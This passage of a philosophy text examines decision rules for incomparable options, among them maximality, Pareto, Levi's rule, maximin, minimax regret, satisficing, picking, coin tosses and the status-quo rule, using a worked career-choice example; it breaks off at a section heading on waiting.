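These theorems show that a set of functions can describe a person's preferences, but not why she should have several functions. Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021) offer a reason in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*. They start from the view that one thing is better than another when people ought to prefer it. When options differ in several respects, there is often no fixed rate for trading one off against another. A range of weights is then admissible, and each choice of weights yields a complete ordering that a person may permissibly have. One option is better than another if every permissible ordering ranks it higher, and the two are equally good if every such ordering ranks them equally. If the orderings disagree, the options are incommensurable. "Better" is transitive on this account because each ordering is. In the career example, each weight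 from 0.4 to 0.6 gives one permissible ordering.

Hájek and Rabinowicz add that incommensurability comes in degrees. They find it hard to say whether Einstein or Bach was the greater genius, somewhat easier to favour Einstein over Chopin, easier still to favour him over Schumann, and easy to favour him over Salieri. They call one thing "almost better" than another if nearly all permissible orderings rank it higher. Law is almost better than busking, because it leads across 96% of the range if equal stretches of the range count equally.

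It would be tempting to discard any option that is almost worse than another, and so to answer the complaint that maximality lets the person choose busking over law. But "almost better" can run in a circle. Hájek and Rabinowicz give three orderings of four options, here from best to worst:

- 3, 2, 1, 4
- 2, 1, 4, 3
- 1, 4, 3, 2

Two of the three orderings rank 2 above 1, two rank 3 above 2, and two rank 4 above 3, yet all three rank 1 above 4. If two-thirds counts as nearly all, a rule that discards every option worse or almost worse than another would leave nothing. A higher threshold would not prevent this, because longer lists of options can produce the same kind of cycle with majorities as close to unanimity as one likes.

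### The Pareto rule

The Pareto rule uses no weights. It excludes an option only if another option offers at least as much of every good and more of at least one. Law with the raise scores the same on meaning as law without it and higher on security, so the rule excludes law without the raise. It permits the other four careers. Busking is among them because no other career matches its score of 9.5 on meaning.

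Yet the clarinet beats busking at every acceptable weight, by 1.6 when meaning has a weight of 0.4 and by 0.9 when it has a weight of 0.6. Busking overtakes the clarinet only when meaning has a weight above 0.857, far outside the range the person accepts. Maximality reduces to the Pareto rule when every weight strictly between 0 and 1 is acceptable. The Pareto rule therefore suits someone who knows only that she wants more of both goods, but this person knows more about her values.

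Wang (2025) makes a similar point in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*. Preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake can both pass the Pareto test, because each offers something the other does not, but nobody finds that choice hard. The test also cannot distinguish a gap in the ranking from a tie.

Wang also describes a case where the rule is useful. Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of policies for allocating donated livers in the United States, and recorded outcomes such as total deaths, regional differences in access and the distance the organs travelled. They could exclude any policy that did worse than another on at least one count and better on none, without deciding how many deaths a given gain in regional equality is worth. They left the choice among the remaining policies to policymakers.

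### Levi's rule

Isaac Levi proposed in 1974 that a choice need not be optimal to be rational, only "admissible". For the careers, this means that the person may choose an option if it has the highest score at some acceptable weight. The three maximal careers have these scores at weight *w*:

- L+: 8.5 − 4.5*w*
- C: 3 + 6*w*
- M: 5.6 + 0.9*w*

L+ and C both score 6.14 when 8.5 − 4.5*w* = 3 + 6*w*, at a weight of about 0.524. L+ is the best career below that weight and C is the best above it. Music teaching (M) comes closest to first place at that weight, but it scores 6.07. Levi's rule therefore permits L+ and C but excludes M, which maximality permits.

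Within the range of acceptable weights, music teaching (M) beats C only below 0.510 and L+ only above 0.537, so it never beats both at the same weight. Levi's rule therefore permits M when the only alternative is C and when the only alternative is L+, but not when all three are available. This violates gamma, the condition that an option permissible on each of two menus is permissible on the combined menu. The rule does satisfy alpha, since an option that is best at some weight is still best at that weight when other options are removed.

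Because Levi's rule fails gamma, pairwise comparisons alone cannot determine what it permits. Suppose music teaching had a security score of 5.8 instead of 5.6. It would still have a gap with L+, C and L, and would still beat busking, so every pairwise comparison would stay the same. But it would now score 6.17 at the weight where L+ and C score 6.14, so Levi's rule would permit it. In *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best*, Levi accepts this feature of his rule and argues that pairwise comparisons are not always enough to evaluate a choice.

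### Two cautious rules

The *worst-case rule*, often called maximin, selects the option whose lowest score across the acceptable weights is highest. An option's regret at a given weight is the best score available at that weight minus its own score, and *minimax regret* selects the option whose largest regret is smallest. Checking the end weights is again enough, because a straight line is lowest at one end, and regret in this example is highest at one end.

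L+ has the best score at a weight of 0.4, with 6.7, and C has the best score at a weight of 0.6, with 6.6. Music teaching scores 5.96 at 0.4, so its regret there is 6.7 − 5.96 = 0.74.

| Option | Lowest score | Regret at 0.4 | Regret at 0.6 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 5.60 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| L+ | 5.80 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| C | 5.40 | 1.30 | 0.00 | 1.30 |
| M | 5.96 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
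| B | 3.80 | 2.90 | 0.90 | 2.90 |

Both rules select music teaching, the maximal career that Levi's rule excludes. Neither rule selects an option that another beats at every acceptable weight, because the better option has a higher minimum score and a smaller maximum regret.

The worst-case rule gives each option a single number, so it treats the person as though she had a complete ranking. For instance, it puts law without the raise above the clarinet, where her own ranking has a gap. Under minimax regret, adding an option she does not take can change her choice between the other two. If only L+ and M are available, the largest regret is 0.34 for L+ and 0.74 for M, so the rule selects L+. Adding the clarinet raises the largest regret of L+ to 0.8, and the rule then selects M. This violates alpha, which both maximality and Levi's rule satisfy.

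### Is music teaching a sensible compromise?

A person who settled on any acceptable weight would choose some other career over music teaching. It is therefore hard to see what reason she would have to choose it, even though it offers a fair amount of both goods and trails the best career by only 0.74 at most.

Evren gives an example that strengthens the doubt. Klaus must book a restaurant for a visiting speaker without knowing whether she prefers meat or vegetarian food. One restaurant is good for meat, another for vegetarian dishes, and a third serves both badly. Klaus has no preference between any two of the restaurants, so the third is maximal. But if its food is bad enough, tossing a coin between the other two gives a better expected result whichever kind of food she prefers.

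The same holds for music teaching. A fair coin toss between L+ and C has an expected meaning score of (4 + 9)/2 = 6.5, the same as music teaching, and an expected security score of (8.5 + 3)/2 = 5.75, compared with 5.6 for music teaching. The toss therefore has the higher expected score at every acceptable weight, so maximality excludes music teaching too once the person counts coin tosses among her options. Evren proves a general result of this kind. If a menu includes every lottery over its options, and the set of functions includes all their weighted averages, then the maximal options are exactly those that are best on some function.

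Lederman proposes that a person who strictly prefers one lottery to another must strictly prefer some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. Our chooser prefers neither L+ nor C to music teaching, and a coin toss can only give her one of those two careers, so on this principle she has no reason to prefer the toss. The principle conflicts with the independence axiom in many cases of incomplete preference.

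Uncertainty about the correct weight does not give the person a reason to choose music teaching either. Suppose one weight is correct but she doesn't know which. Scores change linearly with the weight, so whatever probabilities she gives the different weights, a career's average score is its score at the average weight. The average weight lies within the acceptable range, and music teaching is not best at any weight in that range. She would choose it only if she were also averse to doing badly at some weights.

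The most plausible defence is that she values balance for its own sake, and would rather have a fair amount of both goods than a great deal of one. Simple weighted sums then misdescribe her values. If each extra point of a good matters less than the one before, we might replace each score with its square root before weighing. Music teaching then ranks first at weights from about 0.50 to 0.58, so Levi's rule permits it. Someone drawn to a compromise that no weighting ranks first should therefore first check whether the scores leave out something she cares about. If they don't, and she accepts reasoning by expected scores, choosing the compromise looks like a mistake.

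### Comparing scores across weightings

Maximality and Levi's rule compare careers at one weight at a time. The cautious rules instead compare music teaching's score at 0.4 with L+'s score at 0.6, or the regret at one weight with the regret at another. This assumes that a point means the same at both weights, but the person's preferences don't guarantee that. Doubling every score at 0.6 and leaving the scores at 0.4 alone would not change how she ranks the careers at either weight.

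The weights in the example add up to 1, so one point of meaning plus one point of security is worth 1 at every weighting. Dividing each score by 1 − *w* would instead make one point of security worth 1 at every weighting, and dividing by *w* would do the same for one point of meaning. Rescaling the scores doesn't change the ranking at any weight, but it changes what the cautious rules select.

| Worth 1 at every weighting | Worst-case rule | Minimax regret |
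|---|---|---|
| a point of each good together | M | M |
| a point of security | L+ | M |
| a point of meaning | C | L+ |

With security as the unit, the lowest scores are 11.17 for L+, 9.93 for M and 9 for C. With meaning as the unit, they are 9.67, 10.23 and 11. The worst-case rule can therefore select any of the three maximal careers, depending on a choice of scale that seemed to be only a convention.

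Each scale rests on the assumption that some quantity of goods has the same worth under every weighting of the goods. Someone who denies that meaning and security share a common measure has no obvious reason to accept any such assumption. Evren's theorem does not provide one. It yields an essentially unique set of functions only after we give the values 1 and 0, on every function, to two lotteries, one preferred to the other, and we are free to choose which two. Hájek and Rabinowicz's permissible orderings are only rankings, without scores, so neither cautious rule can be applied to them. Levi's rule still applies, because it depends only on which option comes first in each ordering.

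A defender of the cautious rules might reply that people can sometimes judge how much is at stake on different views of what matters. The person might think that taking the clarinet would be a grave loss if security deserves more weight, while taking law would be a mild disappointment if meaning does. Such judgments would justify a scale, but she has to make them separately, because they do not follow from her preferences and gaps.

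### Where the acceptable weightings come from

The representation theorems construct the set of functions from preferences the person already has, so she cannot use them to decide which weightings to accept. Her preferences among the careers alone do not determine the set either. We could represent the same five-career ranking by every complete ordering that respects her strict preferences. Where she has a gap, some of these orderings favour one career and some favour the other, so together they reproduce her preferences and gaps exactly. One of these orderings is M, L+, C, L, B. If it is acceptable, Levi's rule permits music teaching after all. Her preferences over lotteries would narrow the set much further, but few people have worked theirs out.

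Hájek and Rabinowicz treat the limits on acceptable weights as a question about value. The weights may vary "within certain limits", and an ordering is permissible if it results from a reasonable way of balancing what matters. They do not say where these limits lie, and they allow that the limits may be vague. Engineers often choose weights on practical grounds. Wang describes planning software for self-driving cars that combines safety, comfort, progress and other aims into a single weighted cost. Engineers set the weights through test scenarios, and nobody claims that these weights express a defensible judgment about how to distribute risk.

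Small changes to the limits can matter a great deal. If the highest acceptable weight on meaning were 0.59 instead of 0.6, the largest regret of L+ would fall to about 0.70, and minimax regret would select L+ instead of music teaching. If the highest weight were 0.52, L+ would be the best career at every acceptable weight and the choice would no longer be hard. Levi's rule is less sensitive to the limits, since it permits exactly L+ and C for any range that includes weights on both sides of 0.524 and stays below 0.857, the weight at which busking becomes as good as the clarinet.

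## Satisficing, or choosing what is good enough

Maximality, Levi's rule and the cautious rules all compare the options with one another. *Satisficing* instead compares each option with a standard, the person's *aspiration level*, and permits her to choose any option that meets it. The economist Herbert Simon conceived the idea because he doubted that people could do what the usual theory of choice requires. Simon (1955), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, points out that someone who maximises expected utility must foresee the possible outcomes of each action, rank all of them and give each a probability. He found no evidence that anyone does this when a choice is at all complex.

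People have defended satisficing on three grounds. It may save the time and effort of looking for something better. It may be rational even when the person knows that a better option is available. And it may be the right way to choose between options that cannot be compared. The arguments for these claims differ, and a person can accept one claim without the others.

### Simon's procedure

Simon's main example is a man selling his house, who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. He does not need to work out how much better $18,000 would be than $17,000, because he sorts prices into only two classes, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. The general procedure runs as follows:

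1. Set an aspiration level, which divides the possible outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones.
2. Examine the available actions one at a time.
3. Take the first action whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory.
4. If satisfactory actions are easy to find, raise the level for later choices. If they are hard to find, lower the level or look for actions not yet considered.

Chess players do something similar when they search for a move that wins however the opponent replies. Once they find one, they seldom check whether another move wins too. Simon tried the method on two positions from the middle of a game. From each position, there were about 10²⁴ legal sequences for the next sixteen moves, eight by each player, but he needed to examine fewer than 100.

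One objection is that $16,000 and $25,000 may both be satisfactory, yet any sensible seller would rather have $25,000. Simon replies that offers often arrive in sequence, and the seller must accept or refuse each one before seeing the next. If several acceptable offers arrive on the same day, Simon's seller takes the highest. Simon adds that when extra money matters less and less to the seller, dividing prices into satisfactory and unsatisfactory may approximate the seller's real values well enough.

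A seller with enough information could even calculate the best aspiration level. Simon shows that on any given day the seller should accept an offer only if it is at least as high as the price he can expect by waiting and choosing well afterwards. Suppose, for instance, that one offer arrives each day for three days. It is equally likely to be $14,000, $15,000 or $16,000, waiting costs nothing, and the seller must take whatever comes on the third day. We solve this backwards:

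- On day 3 he can expect $15,000 on average, so on day 2 he should refuse anything lower.
- On day 2 he therefore ends up with $15,000, $15,000 or $16,000, depending on the offer, which averages about $15,333.
- On day 1 he should therefore refuse $15,000 and accept only $16,000.

The best level falls as the deadline approaches. But calculating it requires knowing how likely each offer is on every remaining day, and real sellers rarely know this. Simon expects them to start with a high price, watch the offers, and adjust the price until they receive an offer they accept.

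### A separate level for each good

Simon complained that the classical theory "does not tolerate the incomparability of oranges and apples". He had in mind someone choosing between two jobs that differ in salary, climate, prestige and how pleasant the work is, when these have no common denominator. His solution was to set an aspiration level for each good. If an option provides the amount *V*ᵢ of good *i*, and *k*ᵢ is the level for that good, the option is satisfactory when

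*V*ᵢ ≥ *k*ᵢ for every *i*.

A large amount of one good cannot make up for too little of another, so the person never has to decide how much salary a better climate is worth. Simon applied the same rule to groups, setting a minimum level for each member, and to uncertain prospects, setting a minimum that every possible outcome must reach.

Here is what the rule permits in the career example at four pairs of levels:

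| Level for meaning | Level for security | Careers that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | L, L+, M |
| 6 | 5 | M |
| 7 | 7 | none |
| 9.2 | 0 | B |

With levels of 4 and 5, law is satisfactory both with and without the raise. A person who examines the careers one at a time and comes to law without the raise first will take it, although law with the raise is better at every acceptable weight. With levels of 9.2 and 0, the only satisfactory career is busking, which is worse than the clarinet at every acceptable weight. Satisficing can therefore permit options that maximality excludes, and sometimes it permits only such options.

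Simon admits that his rule may permit several options or none, and expects changing levels to correct this over a series of choices. But when nothing passes, the result depends on which level the person lowers. Suppose she starts with levels of 7 and 7:

- If she lowers only the level for security, the clarinet is the first career to pass, when the level reaches 3.
- If she lowers only the level for meaning, both legal careers pass together, when it reaches 4.
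- If she lowers both by the same amount, music teaching passes first, at 5.6 for each.

Lowering both levels equally is not neutral, because it assumes that giving up a point of meaning is as large a concession as giving up a point of security. Someone who set a separate level for each good because she had no rate of exchange between them has no obvious reason to accept that assumption.

### Saving the cost of search

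In *Rationality within Reason*, Schmidtz (1992) treats satisficing as a rule for when to stop looking. A satisficer in a cafeteria line takes the first meal that is nutritious and tasty enough. An optimiser keeps looking until she reaches the end of the line or runs out of time. A subtler optimiser stops when the probability of finding a better meal, multiplied by the value of finding it, is less than what she would lose by continuing to look. All three may end up with the same meal, but the satisficer does not need to estimate what lies further down the line.

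Schmidtz explains why this can be rational by distinguishing the best result in one part of a person's life from the best life overall. Someone who keeps looking for the best possible house has less time for her work and her children, so she may do better overall by taking a satisfactory house and turning to something else. Calculating exactly when to stop would not always help, because the calculation also takes time and effort, which a small choice such as which toothpaste to buy doesn't justify.

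He suspects that satisficing works best for people who know exactly what they want. Someone who knows more about the options than about her own goals usually does better to set a time limit and take the option she likes best. He reports that Jay Rosenberg listed the features he wanted in a house and resolved to buy the first one with at least 85% of them. The first house he saw scored 85%, and he bought it. Rosenberg's rule differs from setting a separate minimum for each good, because a house can lack one feature if it has enough of the others.

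Laboratory evidence suggests that people do search in roughly this way. In 2011 the economists Andrew Caplin, Mark Dean and Daniel Martin asked subjects to choose among sums written out in words, each of which paid its total in money. They recorded each subject's provisional choices during the search as well as the final one. Many subjects seemed to examine the options in sequence and stop at the first one above a certain value. The experiment supports Simon's account of search, but its options could all be ranked by how much money they paid, so it does not show how people choose between goods they cannot rank.

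Few now dispute that satisficing can save time and effort in searching. *We Are Optimizers*, which argues against stronger forms of satisficing, accepts that stopping at a good-enough price can be part of making the best use of limited time. But this justification applies only while there is something left to search for. It can explain why a person accepts law without the raise before she hears that a raise is available, but not why she would still choose it when she has both offers.

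### Turning down something better

In 1959 Simon wrote that a firm with several alternatives at or above its aspiration level will choose the best of those it knows to be available. Slote (1985), in *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue*, quotes this and goes further, arguing that a rational person may knowingly reject what is better for her and choose what is good enough.

One of Slote's cases is an office worker, neither hungry nor full, who has a refrigerator of free snacks beside his desk. He would enjoy one and isn't dieting, busy or worried about spoiling his dinner, but he declines because he is fine as he is. Missing a snack may be too trivial to count as a real loss, so Slote adds a fairy-tale hero who is allowed one wish and asks for enough money to keep his family comfortable for life. The hero could have asked for more and admits that it would make him better off, but he has no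 interest in it. Slote calls this attitude moderation. It differs from asceticism because the hero wants to be well off up to a point and would choose great wealth over poverty.

Philip Pettit objected that the hero has a reason to choose moderate wealth but no reason to choose it *over* great wealth. Schmidtz makes the same point with a seller who receives two offers at once, $200,000 and $210,000, and prefers the larger. Both are satisfactory, so that cannot be a reason to take the smaller offer instead of the larger, and whatever makes the larger offer better is a reason to take it. Schmidtz concludes that a choice is rational only if the person did not recognise clearly better reasons for choosing something else.

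Slote's first reply is that people do not always need a reason for choosing one option over another, since otherwise Buridan's ass would starve. This reply is weak because the hero has something to gain by asking for more, whereas the ass gains nothing by waiting for a reason when neither haystack is better than the other.

Slote's other reply is better. He says that to a moderate person, the fact that great wealth is far more than she needs can itself be a reason to refuse it. He supports this with the example of someone offered one or two free copies of the morning paper. Many people would take one, even if a second copy would be no trouble to carry and nobody else wanted it. The second copy would make them neither better nor worse off, so their reason must be that they don't need it. A critic could accept this reason only as a way to choose between options that are equally good for the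 person. Slote finds that position unstable, and thinks a consideration that matters at all should sometimes outweigh a gain in well-being. But it might still be too weak to outweigh a large gain, and the newspaper example can't settle this because a person who leaves the second copy loses nothing of value.

*We Are Optimizers* turns this reply against Slote. If moderation is valuable enough to make up for the money the hero gives up, his modest wish was the best one after all. If it is not, it cannot justify the wish. The paper applies the argument to Greenspan's example of a traveller who stays contentedly on the Italian Riviera although she would be happier in Rome. Suppose a day in Rome is worth 12 units and a day on the Riviera 10, seven days remain, and the journey takes one of them and subtracts 2 units for hassle. Going to Rome is then worth 6 × 12 − 2 = 70, the same as staying, so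 we *can* describe the traveller as choosing the best. But if the hassle subtracted only 1 unit, going to Rome would be worth 71, and a traveller who stayed would need some other justification.

Slote replies to this style of argument that someone who sacrifices his life for others may be doing what he most wants, but it would be absurd to conclude that he is pursuing his own greatest good. Similarly, a moderate person may prefer something other than what would benefit her most. Slote uses a similar distinction to deny that she is weak-willed. A weak-willed person does something she judges worse than another action open to her. The moderate person judges only that the *result* of her choice will leave her less well off, and she can still believe that she acted rightly.

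Slote's claim is less radical than it sounds, because his moderate person has a reason to prefer the outcome that is less good for her. She is therefore not choosing against her own preferences. Maximality permits her choice when it is applied to her preferences rather than to her well-being.

A more radical view is that a person may choose one option even though she prefers another, with all her reasons taken into account. Byron, in *Satisficing and Maximizing*, gives the example of someone who has a bottle of Zinfandel and a bottle of Shiraz, prefers the Zinfandel at that moment, and opens the Shiraz because it is satisfactory. If her preference already reflects everything that matters to her, it's hard to see what reason she could have. Byron suggests a possible defence by analogy with heroism, which is morally praiseworthy but not required. Rationality might likewise have a minimum standard,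 so that a person who meets it isn't irrational if she stops short of the best. But heroism is usually considered optional because it requires such a great sacrifice, and she would sacrifice nothing extra by opening the Zinfandel.

The choice between the two legal careers is like the choice between the wines. The person's preference for law with the raise is supposed to include everything she cares about. If she has no use for more security than law already gives her, we should treat every security score above 8 as 8. The two legal careers would then be equally good, and taking the one without the raise would not be choosing something worse. Even Slote doesn't recommend turning down a small, certain gain. He considers a seller who thinks $80,000 is a good price but also has a firm offer of $90,000. He says that holding out for the higher price might be grubbing, but that nothing need stop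 the seller from accepting it once it is firmly offered, since he may turn out to need the extra $10,000.

Slote also criticises the *habit* of always seeking the best. He thinks it makes people less spontaneous, and finds it plausible that it makes them anxious and easily disappointed. Survey research by the psychologist Barry Schwartz and colleagues in 2002 is consistent with this. People who scored higher on a questionnaire about how far they insist on the best tended to report less happiness and more regret. The correlation does not establish that seeking the best makes people unhappy, since unhappy people may find it harder to be satisfied with what they choose. Later researchers also questioned whether the questionnaire measures high standards or difficulty in making decisions. Even if the habit does harm people, that is a reason to stop searching sooner, not to take the worse of two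 offers they already have.

### When the options do not compare

The objection that satisficing permits a person to take something worse does not apply when neither option is worse. If she must choose between law with the raise and music teaching, and she chooses music teaching by satisficing with levels of 6 and 5, she has not passed over a better career. Simon's procedure also works without a rate of exchange between meaning and security, which her values do not provide.

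Schmidtz discusses conflicts of this kind, beginning with a man who must either fight for a cause he believes in or stay with a family that needs him. He thinks such conflicts come with a rich life, because people come to care about their ideals and their families for their own sake. When no option is best overall, a person can still reject any option that advances none of her goals, though she may have to choose among the rest without a reason that favours one of them. Satisficing serves a different purpose in his account, which is to limit how much a person insists on getting from one pursuit so that she can turn to another.

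We can apply this to the careers by setting a sufficient level of one good and seeking as much as possible of the other. If the person decides that 5 is enough security and picks the most meaningful career that provides it, she chooses music teaching. If 3 is enough, she chooses the clarinet. If she needs no security, she chooses busking, even though the clarinet beats it. Setting a level for one good is a sensible way to stop it from dominating a person's choices, but it can also lead her to ignore losses she cares about.

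Separate levels for meaning and security also give a reason to choose music teaching over a coin toss between law with the raise and the clarinet, even though the toss has the higher expected score. With levels of 6 and 5, Simon's procedure rejects the toss because it requires every possible outcome to be satisfactory, and law with the raise would give her too little meaning and the clarinet too little security. If she really needs both minimums, an average above them doesn't make up for an outcome that falls below one of them.

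Such minimums conflict with the acceptable weights. At a weight of 0.4, law with the raise comes first, because its high security makes up for its low meaning. A minimum of 6 for meaning implies that no amount of security can make up for a score below 6. Someone who holds that minimum should therefore not accept a simple weighted sum as a description of her values. If she does accept the weighted sums, she needs to explain why she rejects an option for its shortfall in meaning when her values allow security to compensate for it. Separate minimums avoid the question of how to trade one good for another, but refusing certain trades is also a judgment about value.

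### Satisficing within the maximal set

A person can combine the two rules by first removing every career that is worse than another and then applying her aspiration levels to the rest. The first step leaves the clarinet, music teaching and law with the raise. With levels of 4 and 5, the second step removes only the clarinet. With levels of 6 and 5, it leaves only music teaching. Whatever levels she chooses, the combined rule never permits an option that is worse than another on the menu, such as law without the raise when the raise is available, because the first step removes it.

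The order of the steps matters. With levels of 9.2 and 0, a person who began with the levels would be left with only busking. Nothing remaining would beat it, so she would choose it, even though the clarinet was on the original menu. If she begins with the maximal set, she eliminates busking first and then finds that no maximal career meets her levels. She then knows that her levels conflict with her own preferences, and she can revise them.

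The problem arises because the clarinet beats busking by offering enough extra security to make up for slightly less meaning. Under the Pareto rule, any career that beat a satisfactory one would also be satisfactory, so both orders would permit the same careers.

The combined rule responds to changes in the menu much as maximality does. Satisficing with fixed levels satisfies alpha, gamma and beta, because whether a career passes does not depend on what else is available. In effect, it sorts the careers into those that pass and those that fail, and treats all those that pass as tied. Adding maximality breaks the false tie between the two legal careers, but the combined rule violates beta.

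The combination loses much of what attracted Simon to satisficing, because a person cannot identify the maximal options without knowing the whole menu. While she is still searching, she can only rule out careers that are worse than one she has already found and could still take. The combined rule is therefore best suited to the end of a search, when she has a list and wants to shorten it.

### Choosing the levels

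The combined rule avoids worse options, but its results still depend on the levels. If the level for meaning is 4, increasing the level for security from 5 to 5.7 excludes music teaching and leaves law with the raise as the only career that is both maximal and satisfactory. If the person has no reason to prefer one security level to the other, they are still choosing arbitrarily, only now they are choosing a level instead of a career.

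Simon derives levels from experience, which explains how they change but doesn't justify them. Someone who has found only insecure jobs may come to regard very little security as enough, and her level would then reflect her bad luck rather than her values. Conversely, Schmidtz observes that people's standards tend to rise with their expectations, which can prevent them from appreciating how well their lives are going. He knows of no precise definition of "good enough". Slote's house seller considers what he paid, what similar houses sell for and what houses cost where he is moving. The last of these is the most relevant to his needs, because it shows how much he will need for his next house.

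Thomas Hurka, in *Satisficing and Substantive Values*, distinguishes an absolute standard, which is a fixed level, from a comparative standard, which requires a person to achieve a reasonable percentage of the largest improvement she could make. In bad circumstances, where she will remain below the absolute level whatever she does, the absolute standard requires her to do everything she can, while the comparative standard requires only a reasonable share of the possible improvement. In good circumstances, where she is already above the absolute level, the absolute standard requires nothing more, but the comparative standard still requires some improvement.

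The comparative standard works badly for a choice between unranked careers. It requires a measure of the largest possible improvement, and the person has no single measure of improvement in meaning and security together. She could apply a percentage to each good separately, but her thresholds would then depend on whichever career on the list scores highest on each good. If she requires 70% of the best available meaning, the threshold without busking is 6.3, and music teaching passes. Adding busking, which she would never choose from this list, raises the threshold to 6.65, and music teaching narrowly fails.

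An absolute level avoids this, but something outside the comparison has to determine it. For security, a person may be able to use her rent, debts and the cost of raising children to work out how much income she needs and how long she could manage without work. It is much harder to say what would determine a minimum for meaning. If the minimum for security is 5, she may choose law with the raise if the minimum for meaning is 4, but not if it is higher.

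## Picking, waiting, keeping the status quo or committing

Levi's rule lets the person choose either the clarinet or law with the raise, and maximality also permits music teaching. Neither rule narrows the list further, but she has to end up in one career. She could pick one arbitrarily, toss a coin, stay in whatever career she already has, put off the decision, or commit herself to one option and treat that commitment as a source of reasons.

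### Picking

In 1977 the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser used the word "picking" for selecting an option without a reason to take it rather than another. A shopper who wants soup and finds a shelf of identical tins has a reason to take a tin but no reason to take any particular one. She takes the nearest, since looking for a reason to choose one over another would waste her time.

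That case is a tie, and philosophers disagree about whether a person may also pick when the ranking has a gap. In *Hard Choices*, Chang argues that a person should choose the better option, may pick between equally good ones, and can only plump between incomparable ones. Picking and plumping look the same to an observer, but only a picker acts on the conclusion that the options are equally good. Chang therefore counts picking, but not plumping, as an exercise of rational agency.

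Raz does not need this distinction. On his view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, the person's reasons make both careers eligible, and her will, meaning her ability to choose and to act intentionally, settles which one she takes. John Finnis similarly holds that only the choosing itself settles such a choice. Donald Regan objects that a decision without an adequate reason behind it is "something that happened to the agent rather than something she did". If a want settles the choice, he thinks, it must itself rest on reasons, and it is implausible that those reasons became available only after the others had run out.

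Regan's demand for a reason to choose one option over the other seems too strong. A person who takes up the clarinet can say what she is doing and what is good about it. She can't say why she chose it over law, but a shopper who takes one tin rather than the one next to it can't explain her choice either, and nobody thinks that choice merely happened to her. Regan's objection has more force when the choice begins a long project. A musician has to practise through bad years, and when she wonders whether to retrain as a lawyer, remembering that she once picked music does not give her a reason to continue.

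Elizabeth Anderson argues that some choices, such as what to do on a leisurely Sunday afternoon, are better left to whims and moods than to a comparison of overall value. Chang replies that few choices are like this. Both could be right, but choosing a career is not one of those few choices. Someone who picks can also be swayed by things that should not matter, such as which career appeared first on a list or which friend they spoke to last.

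### Tossing a coin

A coin toss removes those influences because it fixes the odds in advance. This is useful when other people have claims. If two children want the last ticket to a show, a parent who picks may favour one without noticing, and a fair coin prevents that.

A toss can also look attractive as protection against choosing by the wrong weighting. A fair toss between law with the raise and the clarinet has an expected score of 6.05 at a weight of 0.4 and 6.2 at a weight of 0.6. Its lowest score, 6.05, is higher than the lowest score of any single career, the best of which is 5.96 for music teaching. Its largest regret is 0.65, compared with 0.74 for music teaching. Both cautious rules would select the toss if it were an option.

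The protection lasts only until the coin lands. Suppose it selects law with the raise, whose lowest score is 5.8. A new toss would again have a lowest score of 6.05, so the worst-case rule requires the person to toss again. The same would happen if the clarinet came up. Without a cautious rule, she has no such reason to toss, and tossing is only another way of picking. She has a gap between the toss and each of the two careers, because law with the raise beats the toss at 0.4 and the clarinet beats it at 0.6.

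Flipping a coin is a sensible way to choose between some options that a person cannot rank. Suppose someone cannot rank a week walking in the hills against a week by the sea. She would enjoy either, she can take the other holiday next year, and an evening spent deliberating is worth more to her than anything she would gain by it. If the coin lands on the sea and she is disappointed, she has learned something about her preferences and can still book the hills.

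By contrast, letting a coin decide seems wrong for Sartre's student, who is torn between joining the Free French and staying with his mother, who has already lost one son to the war. If he really has a gap between the two courses, the coin cannot select one that he considers worse. But he may never be able to undo the choice, and he will have to go on caring about whichever course he takes. His mother could also ask him to justify leaving her. She might accept that he felt he had to fight, but it would be an insult to tell her that he had tossed a coin. These are good reasons for him to think hard before using a coin, but weaker reasons against using one once he has finished thinking and must decide tonight, provided he can then commit fully to the result.

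In *Hard Choices*, Chang takes the stricter view that a coin toss is fitting between equally good options but irrational between two careers that are on a par. Yet Chang also counts it as rational for a person in this position to "drift" into law because it is the easiest path or would please her parents. Tossing a coin seems no worse, since neither drifting nor tossing goes against the person's reasons. The importance of the choice explains our unease about the coin toss better than parity does, because the lemon sorbet and the apple pie are also on a par and nobody would object to a diner who tossed a coin between them.

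### Keeping what you have

The status-quo rule comes from the economist Truman Bewley, whose theory concerns people who cannot settle on one probability for an event. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, summarise his account of preference as follows. Let Π be the set of probabilities that a person takes seriously, and u her utility function. For two gambles p and q,

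p R q if and only if E_π[u(p)] ≥ E_π[u(q)] for every probability π in Π.

E_π[u(p)] is the expected utility of p when the event has probability π. The structure is the same as in the career example, but with a range of probabilities instead of weights. Bewley also assumed that people keep what they have unless they are offered something they strictly prefer, and he called this assumption inertia.

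One of Nielsen and Rigotti's gambles shows the effect. It pays $14 if a dictionary's word of the day is not a verb and $2 if it is. Suppose a person thinks the probability of a verb is between 1/3 and 1/2, and values money at its face value. At probability π, the gamble is worth 14 − 12π dollars, which is $10 at 1/3 and $8 at 1/2. Under the rule, she should not sell the gamble for less than $10 if she owns it, or pay more than $8 for it if she does not. At $9 she would neither buy nor sell. Cettolin and Riedl (2015) note in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty* that economists have used such incomplete preferences to explain why people cling to what they already have.

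In the careers example, the rule often selects a single career, while maximality allows three. The table shows the results when all five careers are open to a person who already has one of them, assuming that she moves only to a maximal career.

| Career she has now | Careers she strictly prefers to it | Where she ends up |
|---|---|---|
| L | L+ | L+ |
| L+ | none | L+ |
| C | none | C |
| M | none | M |
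| B | L+, C, M | L+, C or M |

The rule implies that the busker should give up busking, but not which alternative she should choose. It gives no guidance to a student with no career yet, unless we count her degree course as her status quo, and the rule doesn't specify whether we should. Like maximality, it takes no account of how lopsided a gap is, so a busker whose only alternative is law without the raise keeps busking. It would also require Sartre's student to stay at home, simply because he already lives there.

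This bias is hard to justify from the ranking itself. Moving may be expensive, and a person may have built friendships and skills around her present work, but these facts belong in the comparison of careers, where they might settle it without any special rule. If she has already counted them and still cannot rank the careers, the rule would require two people with the same values and options to choose differently because one happened to start in law. The rule's defenders can instead argue that it stops a person from drifting back and forth between careers. The money-pump argument addresses whether it also protects her from a ruinous series of trades.

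### Waiting

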